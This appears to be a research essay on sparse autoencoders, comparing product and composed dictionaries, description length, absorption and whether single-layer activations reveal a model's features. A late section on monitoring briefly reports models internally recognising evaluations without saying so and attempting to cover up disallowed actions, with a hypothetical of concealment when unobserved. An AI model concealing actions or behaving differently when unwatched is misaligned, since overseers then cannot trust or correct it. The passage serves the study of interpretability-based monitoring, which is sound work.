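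Nine is not the smallest possible number, however. Call the active values a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, all with strength 1. Pairing them up gives

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) + (a₃ + b₃)

which is the whole activation. Three composed latents are therefore enough, half as many as the product dictionary uses.

An SAE may not be able to find such a pairing. Its encoder computes each latent's value from one weighted sum of the activation, regardless of which other latents are on. A latent that detects a₁ together with b₁ turns on whenever both are present, and the other eight turn on for their own pairs in the same way. To use only three, the encoder would have to select one of six equally good pairings. A one-layer encoder probably could not do this, though a method that searches for the sparsest code separately for each input could. Bushnaq's conclusion therefore seems right for SAEs that limit L0,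 but not for sparse coding in general.

If all 18 factor directions have length one and are at right angles, an L1 penalty would favour the composed dictionary. The product dictionary has an L1 norm of 6, while three paired latents have an L1 norm of 3√2 ≈ 4.24. Nine latents, each a third as strong, also add up to 4.24, and a one-layer encoder can produce them if exactly three values of each factor are always active. On the same activations, an SAE that keeps six latents per input would favour the product dictionary.

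### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. Description length is the total number of bits needed to send a layer's activations, counting both the latents' values for each input and the decoder that turns those values back into activations.

In the simplest code, each latent has its own on/off signal. A latent that is active with probability p then costs, on average,

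H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If the four objects are equally common, each composed latent is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits to encode, or 3.25 bits for all four. Each product latent is active half the time and takes 1 bit, or 4 bits for all four. Bushnaq and Chughtai's claim holds for this code.

But the code is wasteful, because once the friend knows that the object is red, a signal that it isn't blue adds no information. A code that uses the two-by-two structure needs two bits, one for colour and one for shape. Naming one of four composed latents also takes two bits. The best possible code has the same length for both descriptions because each determines the other.

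| Four equally common objects | Product | Composed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Bits per object, separate on/off signals | 4 | 3.25 |
| Bits per object, code that uses the structure | 2 | 2 |
| Directions in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |

The last row is a tie only because 2 × 2 equals 2 + 2. With 12 colours and 30 shapes, on/off signals take 9.9 bits per object with the composed dictionary and 11.3 with the product one. The composed dictionary saves about 1.4 bits per object but has 318 extra directions, which take almost 2 million bits to send in a layer with 768 dimensions at 8 bits per number. It therefore needs fewer bits in total only after about 1.4 million objects. SAEs usually train on far more data than that, and Ayonrinde and colleagues expect the bits spent on inputs to outweigh those spent on the dictionary. With the better code, however, the composed dictionary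 saves nothing per object, so the product dictionary always needs fewer bits in total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues considered a related case with two on/off features, A and B. An SAE can learn a latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, but it doesn't always take fewer bits. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the other, using three latents reduces the average L0 from 1 to 0.75 but increases the number of bits from 2 to 2.43. If instead both are on 45% of the time and each is on alone 5% of the time, using three latents reduces the number of bits from 2 to 1.57. Minimising bits therefore favours separate latents for independent features and combined latents for strongly correlated ones. The result was the opposite for independent colours and shapes because the bits were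 counted as if each latent were a separate on/off signal, which ignores the fact that "red" and "blue" are never on together.

Description length does rule out some absurd dictionaries. As a commenter on Till's post pointed out, an SAE of unlimited width could give every activation its own latent and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that an ordinary SAE for GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and 65 active, takes about 1,405 bits per token. By the same formula, one latent for every possible 128-token text would take about 2,000 bits per token. (They report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied two terms that the formula adds.) In SAEs trained on handwritten digits, they found that the SAEs with the shortest descriptions had latents that looked like pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits. Pen strokes are more useful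 to people for describing digits, but the experiment did not involve a network that recognizes the digits.

### Splitting, absorption and composition in language models

In SAEs trained on language models, composition is easy to confuse with splitting and absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the three as separate failures and gives "red triangle" as an example of composition.

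Splitting replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l. They considered this fairly harmless, since a researcher can find both latents and treat them as a pair. Splitting is also composition when the narrower latents add a second factor with its own direction, as when "red square" and "red circle" latents replace a "red" latent.

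Absorption leaves the general latent in place, but that latent no longer fires on some inputs that have its feature. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and switch off the general "starts with S" latent on that word. The reconstruction stays the same, with one active latent instead of two.

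Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly, even though they sometimes occurred together. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only alongside the common one. The SAE's latent for the rare feature then included the common feature's direction as well, and the common feature's own latent was inactive whenever the rare one appeared. This lowered the average L0 for the two features from 0.30 to 0.25.

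The same thing happened in every language-model SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more often in wider and sparser SAEs. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that generally detected words starting with S failed to activate on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active instead. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing all of that contribution except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. So for this task, the model was using one part of what the SAE had merged into a single latent. The researchers could establish this only by changing the activations and measuring the model's output, neither of which is part of the SAE's loss.

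### Taking latents apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for composition directly. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one to compare the two. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

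The researchers then trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. They used one with 2,304 meta-latents to break down 49,152 latents from GPT-2, with about four active for each. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from such an SAE made the decomposition only slightly worse.

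This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are partly sums of simpler directions. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could include interaction directions specific to Einstein, simpler parts that the meta-SAE missed, or noise. A meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its parts may be composed too. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives the correct units and recommended choosing the size to suit the task.

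*MetaSAEs* (2026) turned the diagnosis into a training method by training an SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalising latents that the meta-SAE could easily decompose. At a fixed L0 of 64, the resulting latents occurred together less often and scored better on automated tests of interpretability. The effect grew with the weight of the penalty and disappeared without the penalty. But the method favours the product description by design, so it would penalise an additive "red square" latent even in a model whose later neurons respond only to red squares.

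Another way to favour product structure is to build it into the SAE. KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*, divides its latents into groups, each with two short lists of detectors. If detector i in the first list has value pᵢ and detector j in the second has value qⱼ, the latent for the pair has the value

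zᵢⱼ = √(pᵢqⱼ) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

For example, two colour detectors and two shape detectors would produce four latents, and the "red square" latent would be active only when the "red" and "square" detectors both are. The encoder is a product representation, but the decoder has a separate direction for each pair, so it can also represent interactions.

Kurochkin and colleagues designed KronSAE mainly to save computing power. With a small training budget, it explained up to 4.3% more variance than a top-k SAE while using about 55% fewer parameters. With ten times the budget, its advantage in reconstruction disappeared, but it still used 46% fewer parameters. It had less absorption than the top-k SAE and about as much splitting. The individual detectors were harder to interpret than the latents for their combinations. One detector, for example, responded to comparisons, spiritual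 topics and geography at different strengths. So the grid made the SAE more efficient but didn't recover clean factors like "red" and "square".

Bushnaq and Chughtai had anticipated this kind of solution and called it "cheating". A researcher who builds in a two-by-two grid must already know that the model uses one.

### Codes for new combinations

If latents stood for separate properties, describing a shovel as yellow should add latents for "yellow" and keep the ones for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel." They compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. In artificial data made from known directions, however,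 sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for both parts.

Composed latents could cause this loss if a latent for yellow tools replaced one for tools. Absorption could too, but SAEs designed to reduce it showed the same general pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubted that interference between overlapping directions could account for the whole loss. A simpler possibility is that the model itself represents "shovel" differently after "yellow", since attention carries information from the adjective to the noun. Some of the lost latents would then reflect a real change in the activations rather than a fault in the dictionary. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, which fits this explanation for at least some of them.

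Unseen combinations are a harder test. Suppose an SAE's training data include red squares, red circles and blue squares but no blue circles. A product dictionary can still represent a blue circle as "blue" plus "circle". A composed dictionary has only three latents, and in an additive layer it would need

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

The SAE cannot use this formula because its latents never take negative values.

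In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on artificial activations in superposition, leaving some combinations of factors out of the training data. SAEs did poorly on the missing combinations, and more training data did not close the gap. Given the true dictionary, an algorithm that searched for a sparse code for each input reached about 97% accuracy on a yes/no question about one factor, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 factors. The same algorithm did little better than the SAE's own encoder when it used the SAE's dictionary, so the main fault was in the learned directions. Composed latents would cause such a failure, but so would other errors in the directions. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on natural text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

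A dictionary can handle every combination and still have latents whose effects on the model are not separate. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing latents one at a time and in groups to test whether their effects on later computation are additive. The conjunctive reader from the earlier two-dimensional example, ReLU(0.5x + y − 1), shows why they might not be. On a red square, removing either "red" or "square" lowers its output from 1 to 0, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not by 2. The SAE's decoder adds the two latents' contributions, but the neuron responds to their combination.

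We could replace that neuron with a separate reader, ReLU(0.5x), without changing anything earlier in the network. The activations would stay the same, so the SAE's training data, loss and best dictionary would too, whether the researcher minimised L0, L1 or bits. Bushnaq made the corresponding point about the example with nine values per factor, where the 18 product latents are sparser but the model could still be using the 81 composed ones. Sparsity can favour either description, but it is not evidence about which one the model uses unless there is a separate reason to think that models read their activations along the sparsest available directions.

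## What makes a feature the model's own

Bushnaq and Chughtai's criticism of SAEs depends on a distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the statistical structure of a layer. Features of the model are the variables that the model's own computation is organised around. Bushnaq and Chughtai suggested finding the first kind by looking for the decomposition of each layer that takes the fewest bits to describe, and the second by looking for the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. Every feature is a node in this graph, and an edge joins one feature to a later one if the model uses the first to compute the second. A good decomposition would give a graph with few edges, in which circuits with different functions form separate modules.

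The features found in a model's activations can differ from the features the model uses for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Suppose every input to a network is a pair of numbers (x, y) on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y separately. Its activations are transformed inputs, so they lie on a curve too. A researcher could find that curve and think it is important, although no part of the network uses it.

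A variable that the model uses can also be hard to see in its activations. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds their outputs with weights 1, 2 and 2. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the result is 0, 1, 4 and 9, so at these points the network computes x². We can identify the direction (1, 2, 2) from the next layer's weights, but not from the activations alone. Bushnaq and Chughtai gave a version with ten neurons, then imagined a layer of 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions at once. Each function would occupy ten dimensions that overlap with those of other functions, and later layers might use only one direction in each ten-dimensional space.

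### Information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers often use a weaker standard than a causal graph, counting a property as represented if a probe can decode it or if changing it in the activations changes the model's output. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) made both ideas precise and added a third condition, drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone might explain the error by saying that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, and Harding asks what would make that explanation true.

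Harding's first condition, Information, requires the activations to carry information about the property. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe that predicts Z well shows that little uncertainty remains. If our four coloured shapes are equally common, the additive layer carries 1 bit about whether the object is red and 0.81 bits about whether it is a red square. No uncertainty remains in either case, so both properties pass.

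A latent can carry readable information about the input without belonging to any computation the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to judge where the latent was active. In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies, which had learned nothing, as for the trained models. The random copies' latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers.

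The Use condition requires the model to use the information for its task. To test this, a researcher reduces the activation's information about the property, leaves its information about every other property alone, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding imagines a model choosing between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". An edit meant to erase whether each noun is singular or plural might also scramble information about the sentence's grammatical structure. If the model then chose the wrong verb, the error would not show that it had used the nouns' number.

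The test also requires some idea of how later layers decode the activation. Harding proposes measuring the information with every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. If the layers are linear, for example, only linear probes would qualify. How to choose these probes remains an open problem.

In the red square example, no edit can erase one property and leave the others alone, as the requirement demands. The additive layer has only two coordinates, one for colour and one for shape. An edit that preserves both preserves the whole activation, so it cannot erase "red square". Nor can an edit erase "red" while keeping "red square", since a red square is red. Harding expects researchers to relax the requirement in practice. But if we relax it and set the colour coordinate to zero, the neuron ReLU(0.5x) falls from 1 to 0 on a red square, and the activation loses information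 about both "red" and "red square". This result could support the claim that the model uses either one. Repeating the edit on a red circle would help, because a component that reads colour separately from shape would respond there too. Later experiments use comparisons of this kind.

Misrepresentation requires that the activation could be wrong about the property. We test this by correcting the mistake and checking whether the output improves. Suppose a blurred red square produces (2, −1), the activation for a red circle. With the product dictionary, we replace "circle" with "square", which adds (0, 2). Replacing "red circle" with "red square" in the composed dictionary's description adds the same vector, so the model gives the same output.

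Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They can establish that a model uses the information about red squares in its activations, but not whether it uses colour and shape separately.

### The argument from identical activations

Bushnaq and Chughtai's case against relying on one layer's activations can be written as an argument with four premises:

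1. More than one dictionary can reconstruct the same activations.
2. Two models can have the same activations at a layer but different readers after it.
3. A method that uses only that layer's activations gives the same answer for both models.
4. The two models have different features.

It follows that the method is wrong about at least one of the models, so it cannot be reliable across all possible models.

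The two-dimensional layer establishes the first two premises because it has two exact dictionaries and can have different readers. The third premise is almost true by definition, since an SAE's latents vary with its random starting point but not with later neurons, whose activations it isn't trained on. This premise would not apply to a method that also used the next layer's activations, since those include the readers' outputs.

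The fourth premise depends on an account of what the model's features are, which the simplest-graph criterion provides. Someone who counts any decodable property as a feature would reject the premise, because the same properties are decodable in both models.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is about possible models, and researchers study trained ones. Training adjusts each layer using error signals that pass back through the layers that read it, so a layer's geometry and its readers may be related. For example, if conjunctive readers nearly always came with interaction directions, the parallelogram test would be a fairly good guide to how a model reads colour and shape. But researchers would first have to examine the readers in many trained models to find out whether such a rule holds, so trust in a method that uses only activations would rest on evidence from outside the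 activations.

### Counting connections

We can work out the simplest-graph criterion exactly for a layer with 10 colours and 10 shapes. The product graph has 20 latents and the composed graph has 100. Suppose K later neurons are separate readers, each responding to one colour or one shape, and J are conjunctive readers, each responding to one colour-shape combination. A latent is connected to a reader if removing the latent can change the reader's output.

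A separate reader for "red" needs one connection in the product graph. In the composed graph it needs ten, from "red square", "red circle" and the eight other red latents. A conjunctive reader for red squares needs two connections in the product graph, from "red" and "square", and one in the composed graph. The totals are

product: K + 2J

composed: 10K + J

The composed graph is simpler when 10K + J < K + 2J, which means J > 9K. With 5 separate readers and 100 conjunctive ones, the product graph has 205 connections and the composed graph has 150. With 20 separate readers, one for each colour and shape, the product graph has 220 and the composed graph has 300, so the product graph is simpler even though five out of six readers are conjunctive. With n colours and n shapes, the condition is J > (n − 1)K. In our original example, with two of each, the composed graph is therefore simpler whenever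 conjunctive readers outnumber separate ones.

These totals depend on what counts as a connection. Suppose the 20 colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles, and a conjunctive reader has weight 1 along "red", weight 1 along "square" and a bias of −1. Its output is 2 − 1 = 1 for a red square and 1 − 1 = 0 for a red circle. We drew no connection from the "red circle" latent because removing it doesn't change the output, but it does add 1 to the reader's weighted sum. If we count every non-zero contribution, the reader has 19 connections in the composed graph (one from "red square", nine from the other red latents and nine from the other square ones) and still has two in the product graph, so the product graph is always simpler.

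Bushnaq and Chughtai's criterion covers the whole model, so it should also count connections into the layer. If earlier neurons detect each colour and each shape separately, the product latents need 20 incoming connections. The composed latents need 200, because each composed latent depends on both a colour and a shape. We could also add a penalty for every latent.

| What adds to the count | Product graph | Composed graph | Composed graph is simpler when |
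|---|---|---|---|
| Latents whose removal can change a reader's output | K + 2J | 10K + J | J > 9K |
| The same, plus one for each latent | K + 2J + 20 | 10K + J + 100 | J > 9K + 80 |
| The same as the first row, plus connections from separate colour and shape detectors | K + 2J + 20 | 10K + J + 200 | J > 9K + 180 |
| Every non-zero contribution to a reader | K + 2J | 10K + 19J | Never |

Counting only the connections in use on a single input reverses the bias. When the model processes a red square, a separate reader for "red" uses one connection in either graph, while a conjunctive reader for red squares uses two in the product graph and one in the composed graph. The composed graph therefore never uses more connections, even if almost every reader is separate. L0 has the same bias because it is lower for one active latent than for two, so counting connections one input at a time would bring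 back the problem the criterion was supposed to solve.

If all the readers are separate, the composed graph is not simpler under any of these rules, though it ties under the single-input count. If many readers are conjunctive, the rules give different results. The criterion therefore gives a definite answer only once a counting rule is stated, and a model with many readers of both kinds may have no single best dictionary.

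### Structure visible in the activations

One commenter objected that we don't need later layers to notice the product structure. In the coloured-shapes example, a researcher could see from the activations alone that the space splits into a colour part and a shape part. If so, the problem would be with methods that push too hard for sparsity, not with every method that looks at one layer at a time.

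The reply was that the activations may have this structure without the model using it. Being able to split them into colour and shape doesn't establish that the split matches the model's features. The additive layer with a conjunctive reader is an example.

The commenter also described a range of views. The most optimistic is that sensible assumptions such as sparsity and additivity recover most of the model's features, and later layers are needed only for unusual cases. A middle view is that many dictionaries fit but are closely related, so finding any of them is progress. The most pessimistic is that every decomposition of a single layer is misleading unless it takes later layers into account. The commenter thought the examples were suggestive but not enough to rule out the more optimistic views. Bushnaq and Chughtai agreed that they had no decisive argument, which is why they wrote "may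 be doomed" in their title.

For coloured shapes, the middle view seems most plausible, because a researcher who has one dictionary and knows how it is built can work out the other. This is harder with large dictionaries, because they contain splitting, absorption and errors, and there is no list of the factors.

### Adding up attributions

Another commenter thought the choice between the dictionaries didn't matter. Red squares and red circles are the only red things in the example, so the effects of their two latents on a later feature should add up to the effect of "red". On this view, models don't compute with human concepts. The researcher's job is to translate what models do into concepts people understand, and "red square" would be a good translation.

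In the weighted sum inside a neuron, the effects of removing "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of removing "red", because the vectors for "square" and "circle" cancel. After a ReLU, they may not add up this way. The neuron ReLU(y) outputs 1 for squares and 0 for circles, whatever their colour, so removing "red" never changes its output. But removing "red square" from a red square lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing "red circle" from a red circle leaves it at 0. These effects add up to a drop of 1, so a researcher who added them would wrongly conclude that redness affects the neuron's output.

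Comparing them with "blue square" and "blue circle", whose effects also add up to 1, would reveal the mistake. So the composed dictionary preserves the information, but the researcher has to find and compare all the related latents. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, that means comparing 100 effects to discover that one neuron ignores colour.

Bushnaq and Chughtai's side replied more generally that the objection would equally justify using raw neurons. Neurons reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly, which SAEs don't, and their effects also add up to the right totals. Suppose our layer stored u = x + y and v = x − y in its two neurons. A red square would give (u, v) = (3, 1), and the colour reader would compute ReLU(0.25u + 0.25v), with 0.75 coming from u and 0.25 from v. The total of 1 is correct, but neither neuron stands for colour. We would still have to work out from the later computation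 that u and v should be combined, which is what a decomposition was supposed to do.

The commenter accepted part of this but thought human-readable concepts still made a large difference. A reader can tell what the layer contains from "red square" but not from u = 3. That is a good reason to prefer a readable dictionary, but it implies that readability and matching the model's computation are different goals.

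### Neurons as units

Some researchers now defend raw neurons as the right units, although the comparison with them was meant to make the objection look absurd. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that ordinary neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers came to believe. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's poles are the positive and negative ends of its range.

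The argument relies partly on how later neurons read earlier ones. In a well-known early example of superposition, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the example, thought the model stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now rejects that interpretation because "nothing reads that combination".

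In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later ones used its output, then sorted the results into groups they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each run raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

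These results weaken the reply about raw neurons for the kind of neuron in these studies. Those neurons sit in layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so each one is a unit in the model's computation. The coordinates of a transformer's running sum, including u and v in our example, have no such special status.

But the neuron studies don't show that activations alone are enough. Tigges and colleagues used attribution and interventions, and Cammarata's argument about the dog neurons depends on what later neurons read. If neurons are often as clear as these studies report, they may matter to the red-square question mainly as readers. A neuron that responds to red squares but not to other red things or other squares is direct evidence of a conjunctive reader, whichever dictionary describes the layer before it.

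### Steering as a test

A more practical objection is that a feature is real enough if researchers can use it to change the model's behaviour. Steering does this by adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. An important example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness that it was being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods.

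Steering is a good test of whether a direction affects the output, but it doesn't show which dictionary matches the computation. Adding (4, 2), twice the "red square" direction, to the activation for a blue circle, (−2, −1), gives (2, 1). A model with the separate reader ReLU(0.5x) then behaves as if the object were red, and a model with the conjunctive reader ReLU(0.5x + y − 1) behaves as if it were a red square. Both readers' outputs rise from 0 to 1. Replacing "blue" with "red" and "circle" with "square" adds the same vector, so the result supports the product dictionary equally well.

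This ambiguity may not matter if the aim is only to produce a particular change on inputs like those already tested. But a successful steering vector would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of a different vector. Changing blue to red also works for circles in the model with the separate reader, whereas changing a blue circle to a red one leaves the output at 0 in the model with the conjunctive reader.

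### Simplicity and the researcher's description

The most serious objection is to the simplest-graph criterion itself. Both graphs describe the same numbers passing through the same weights. Simplicity seems to be a virtue of the researcher's description, so it is unclear why the simpler graph should describe the model more accurately.

Part of this is right, because the researcher chooses whether to count non-zero contributions or effects on the output, and that choice can change which graph is simpler. Bushnaq and Chughtai also presented the criterion as only one possible way to make their idea precise. Harding takes seriously the possibility that representational explanations of models are mistaken. If they are, we might be able to explain a model only by its low-level arithmetic or by the relation between its inputs and outputs, with no true account in between in terms of colours, shapes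 or parts of speech.

But the weights and activations determine K and J, so two researchers with different ideas of simplicity would count the same readers. The graph summarises facts about many such readers, and a better summary makes it easier to predict what the model will do. This fits how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making, which is being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

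The best defence of the criterion is that a simple graph tends to be useful because it doesn't repeat the same fact many times. The ten connections from red latents to a colour reader all follow from one weight vector, and a graph with a single connection from "red" shows that regularity directly. This defence doesn't require the model to contain a single correct graph, so the phrase "features of the model" may imply slightly more than the criterion can support.

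### Editing, prediction and monitoring

The difference matters most when an engineer wants to edit the model. Suppose a neuron triggers a warning for anything red, and the engineer wants to stop the warning for red squares only. The composed graph shows a connection from "red square" to the warning that the engineer might try to cut, but the neuron has no separate weight for it. Lowering the neuron's weight along "red" would weaken the warning for every red object. Adding a negative weight along "square" would turn the neuron from a separate reader into a conjunctive one that responds to red things unless they are square. The product graph shows that the edit requires a new computation.

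Edits to activations can also fail if the layer has an interaction direction. In our three-dimensional layer, a red circle is (2, −1, −1) and a red square is (2, 1, 1). Replacing "circle" with "square" using a product dictionary that lacks the interaction gives (2, 1, −1). The neuron ReLU(y) correctly outputs 1, but the conjunctive reader ReLU(0.5x + y + z − 2) outputs 0, although it would output 1 for a real red square. The engineer could not have predicted this failure from the activations alone.

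Prediction raises a similar problem. Suppose researchers have measured a reader's response to all of the 100 coloured shapes except the purple star. If they know that the reader responds to purple whatever the shape, they can predict that it will respond to the purple star. They can't predict this from a list of 99 composed latents until they notice the pattern. But if the reader is conjunctive, they need to know which combination it detects, not just that the layer contains "purple" and "star".

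For monitoring, a readable concept may be enough. Someone who wants to know whether a picture contains a red square can use either dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods.

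A description like "the model believes this is a test" can help an auditor decide where to look, even though it doesn't show whether later layers use that belief separately or only in combination with something else. But the description may include information that the model carries and doesn't use, because both used and unused information help with accurate reconstruction. Bushnaq and Chughtai thought that features without a clean relation to the computation could mislead even a monitor, and the researchers' independent checks are a sensible response to that risk.

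Monitoring also requires knowing what a model is distinguishing, which we can't learn from its weights. A commenter pointed out that even if we know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are. We can learn that from activations on real inputs, so even someone who wants to decompose weights has a reason to study activations.

The large laboratories have moved towards these practical uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact.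 It now gives priority to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading outputs may therefore catch fewer failures, which makes monitors that inspect activations more important. For monitoring, a reliable sign that a model is planning something harmful would be valuable even if nobody knew which dictionary matched the model's computation.

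Anthropic's team also investigates the causes of particular incidents, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. The distinction between separate and conjunctive readers could matter here too. Suppose a model hid an action while it believed that nobody was watching and that it had failed its task. A monitor could usefully flag either belief, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know whether the first belief was enough to cause the concealment or both were needed.

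## When different circuits read the same activations differently

Applying the simplest-graph criterion means looking for one dictionary that works for every circuit that reads a layer. Bushnaq has argued that this search may be misguided, because the features those circuits read do not have to fit together into a single dictionary.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq imagined a language model that stores 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot", in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. Those 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, so each animal is also a particular combination of attribute values.

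Some of the model's circuits read animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read attribute directions, and one of these might use furriness to infer that an animal could cause problems for people with allergies. A circuit unrelated to animals, such as one that stores a fact about economic growth, might also read the size direction.

The animals are in superposition. If their directions have length one and are spread at random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14. The closest of the other 999 animals overlaps with "elephant" by about 0.4, so a neuron with weights along "elephant" and a bias of −0.5 can detect elephants in texts that mention only one animal.

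With an animal dictionary, the elephant circuits have one connection each, but a circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections that matter together. With an attribute dictionary, the size circuit has one connection, but a circuit that links "space" and "cat" to rainbows uses 50 connections to detect the cat.

### Counting the activation twice

The obvious remedy is to put all 1,050 features in one dictionary. Call this part of the activation h. Write c for the animals' values and f for their directions, and s and g for the attributes' values and directions. Then

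h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀

h = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s₅₀g₅₀

Each sum already equals the whole activation, so together they give 2h. Halving every value restores the total:

h = ½(c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀) + ½(s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀)

But the "elephant" latent has the value 0.5, while the elephant circuit reads 1. The circuit gets half of its input from that latent and the other half from the 50 attribute latents. Likewise, a circuit that reads size gets half of its input from the animal latents. Bushnaq called this the worst of both worlds. A better encoder would not help, because the values are the problem, however the dictionary computes them.

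The same thing happens with colours and shapes. If we use both dictionaries for a red square in our two-dimensional layer, the reconstruction is (4, 2) instead of (2, 1). At half strength they add up correctly:

½(2, 0) + ½(0, 1) + ½(2, 1) = (2, 1)

If we remove "red", the activation becomes (1, 1), and the colour reader ReLU(0.5x) falls from 1 to 0.5 instead of 0, because "red square" still supplies the other half. Any other split, such as 30% and 70%, has the same problem.

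With 10 colours and 10 shapes, we can count the connections by the same rule as before:

| Dictionary | Reader for "red" | Reader for red squares only |
|---|---|---|
| Product, 20 latents | 1 | 2 |
| Composed, 100 latents | 10 | 1 |
| Both at half strength, 120 latents | 11 | 3 |

The combined dictionary is worse than either of the others for both readers.

One commenter suggested picking the shortest description for each input separately. An ordinary rabbit would be described as "bunny", and a very cute one as "bunny" plus 0.2 of "cute". This avoids counting anything twice, but the values are still wrong for some circuits. If an ordinary rabbit has a cuteness of 0.14, a circuit that reads cuteness receives 0.34 from the very cute rabbit, while the "cute" latent has the value 0.2.

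### Three separate claims

Bushnaq used the example to separate three claims that researchers often run together:

- Each feature is a scalar, meaning a single number for each input.
- Each feature can be read linearly, so that the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction gives roughly that number.
- The activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction.

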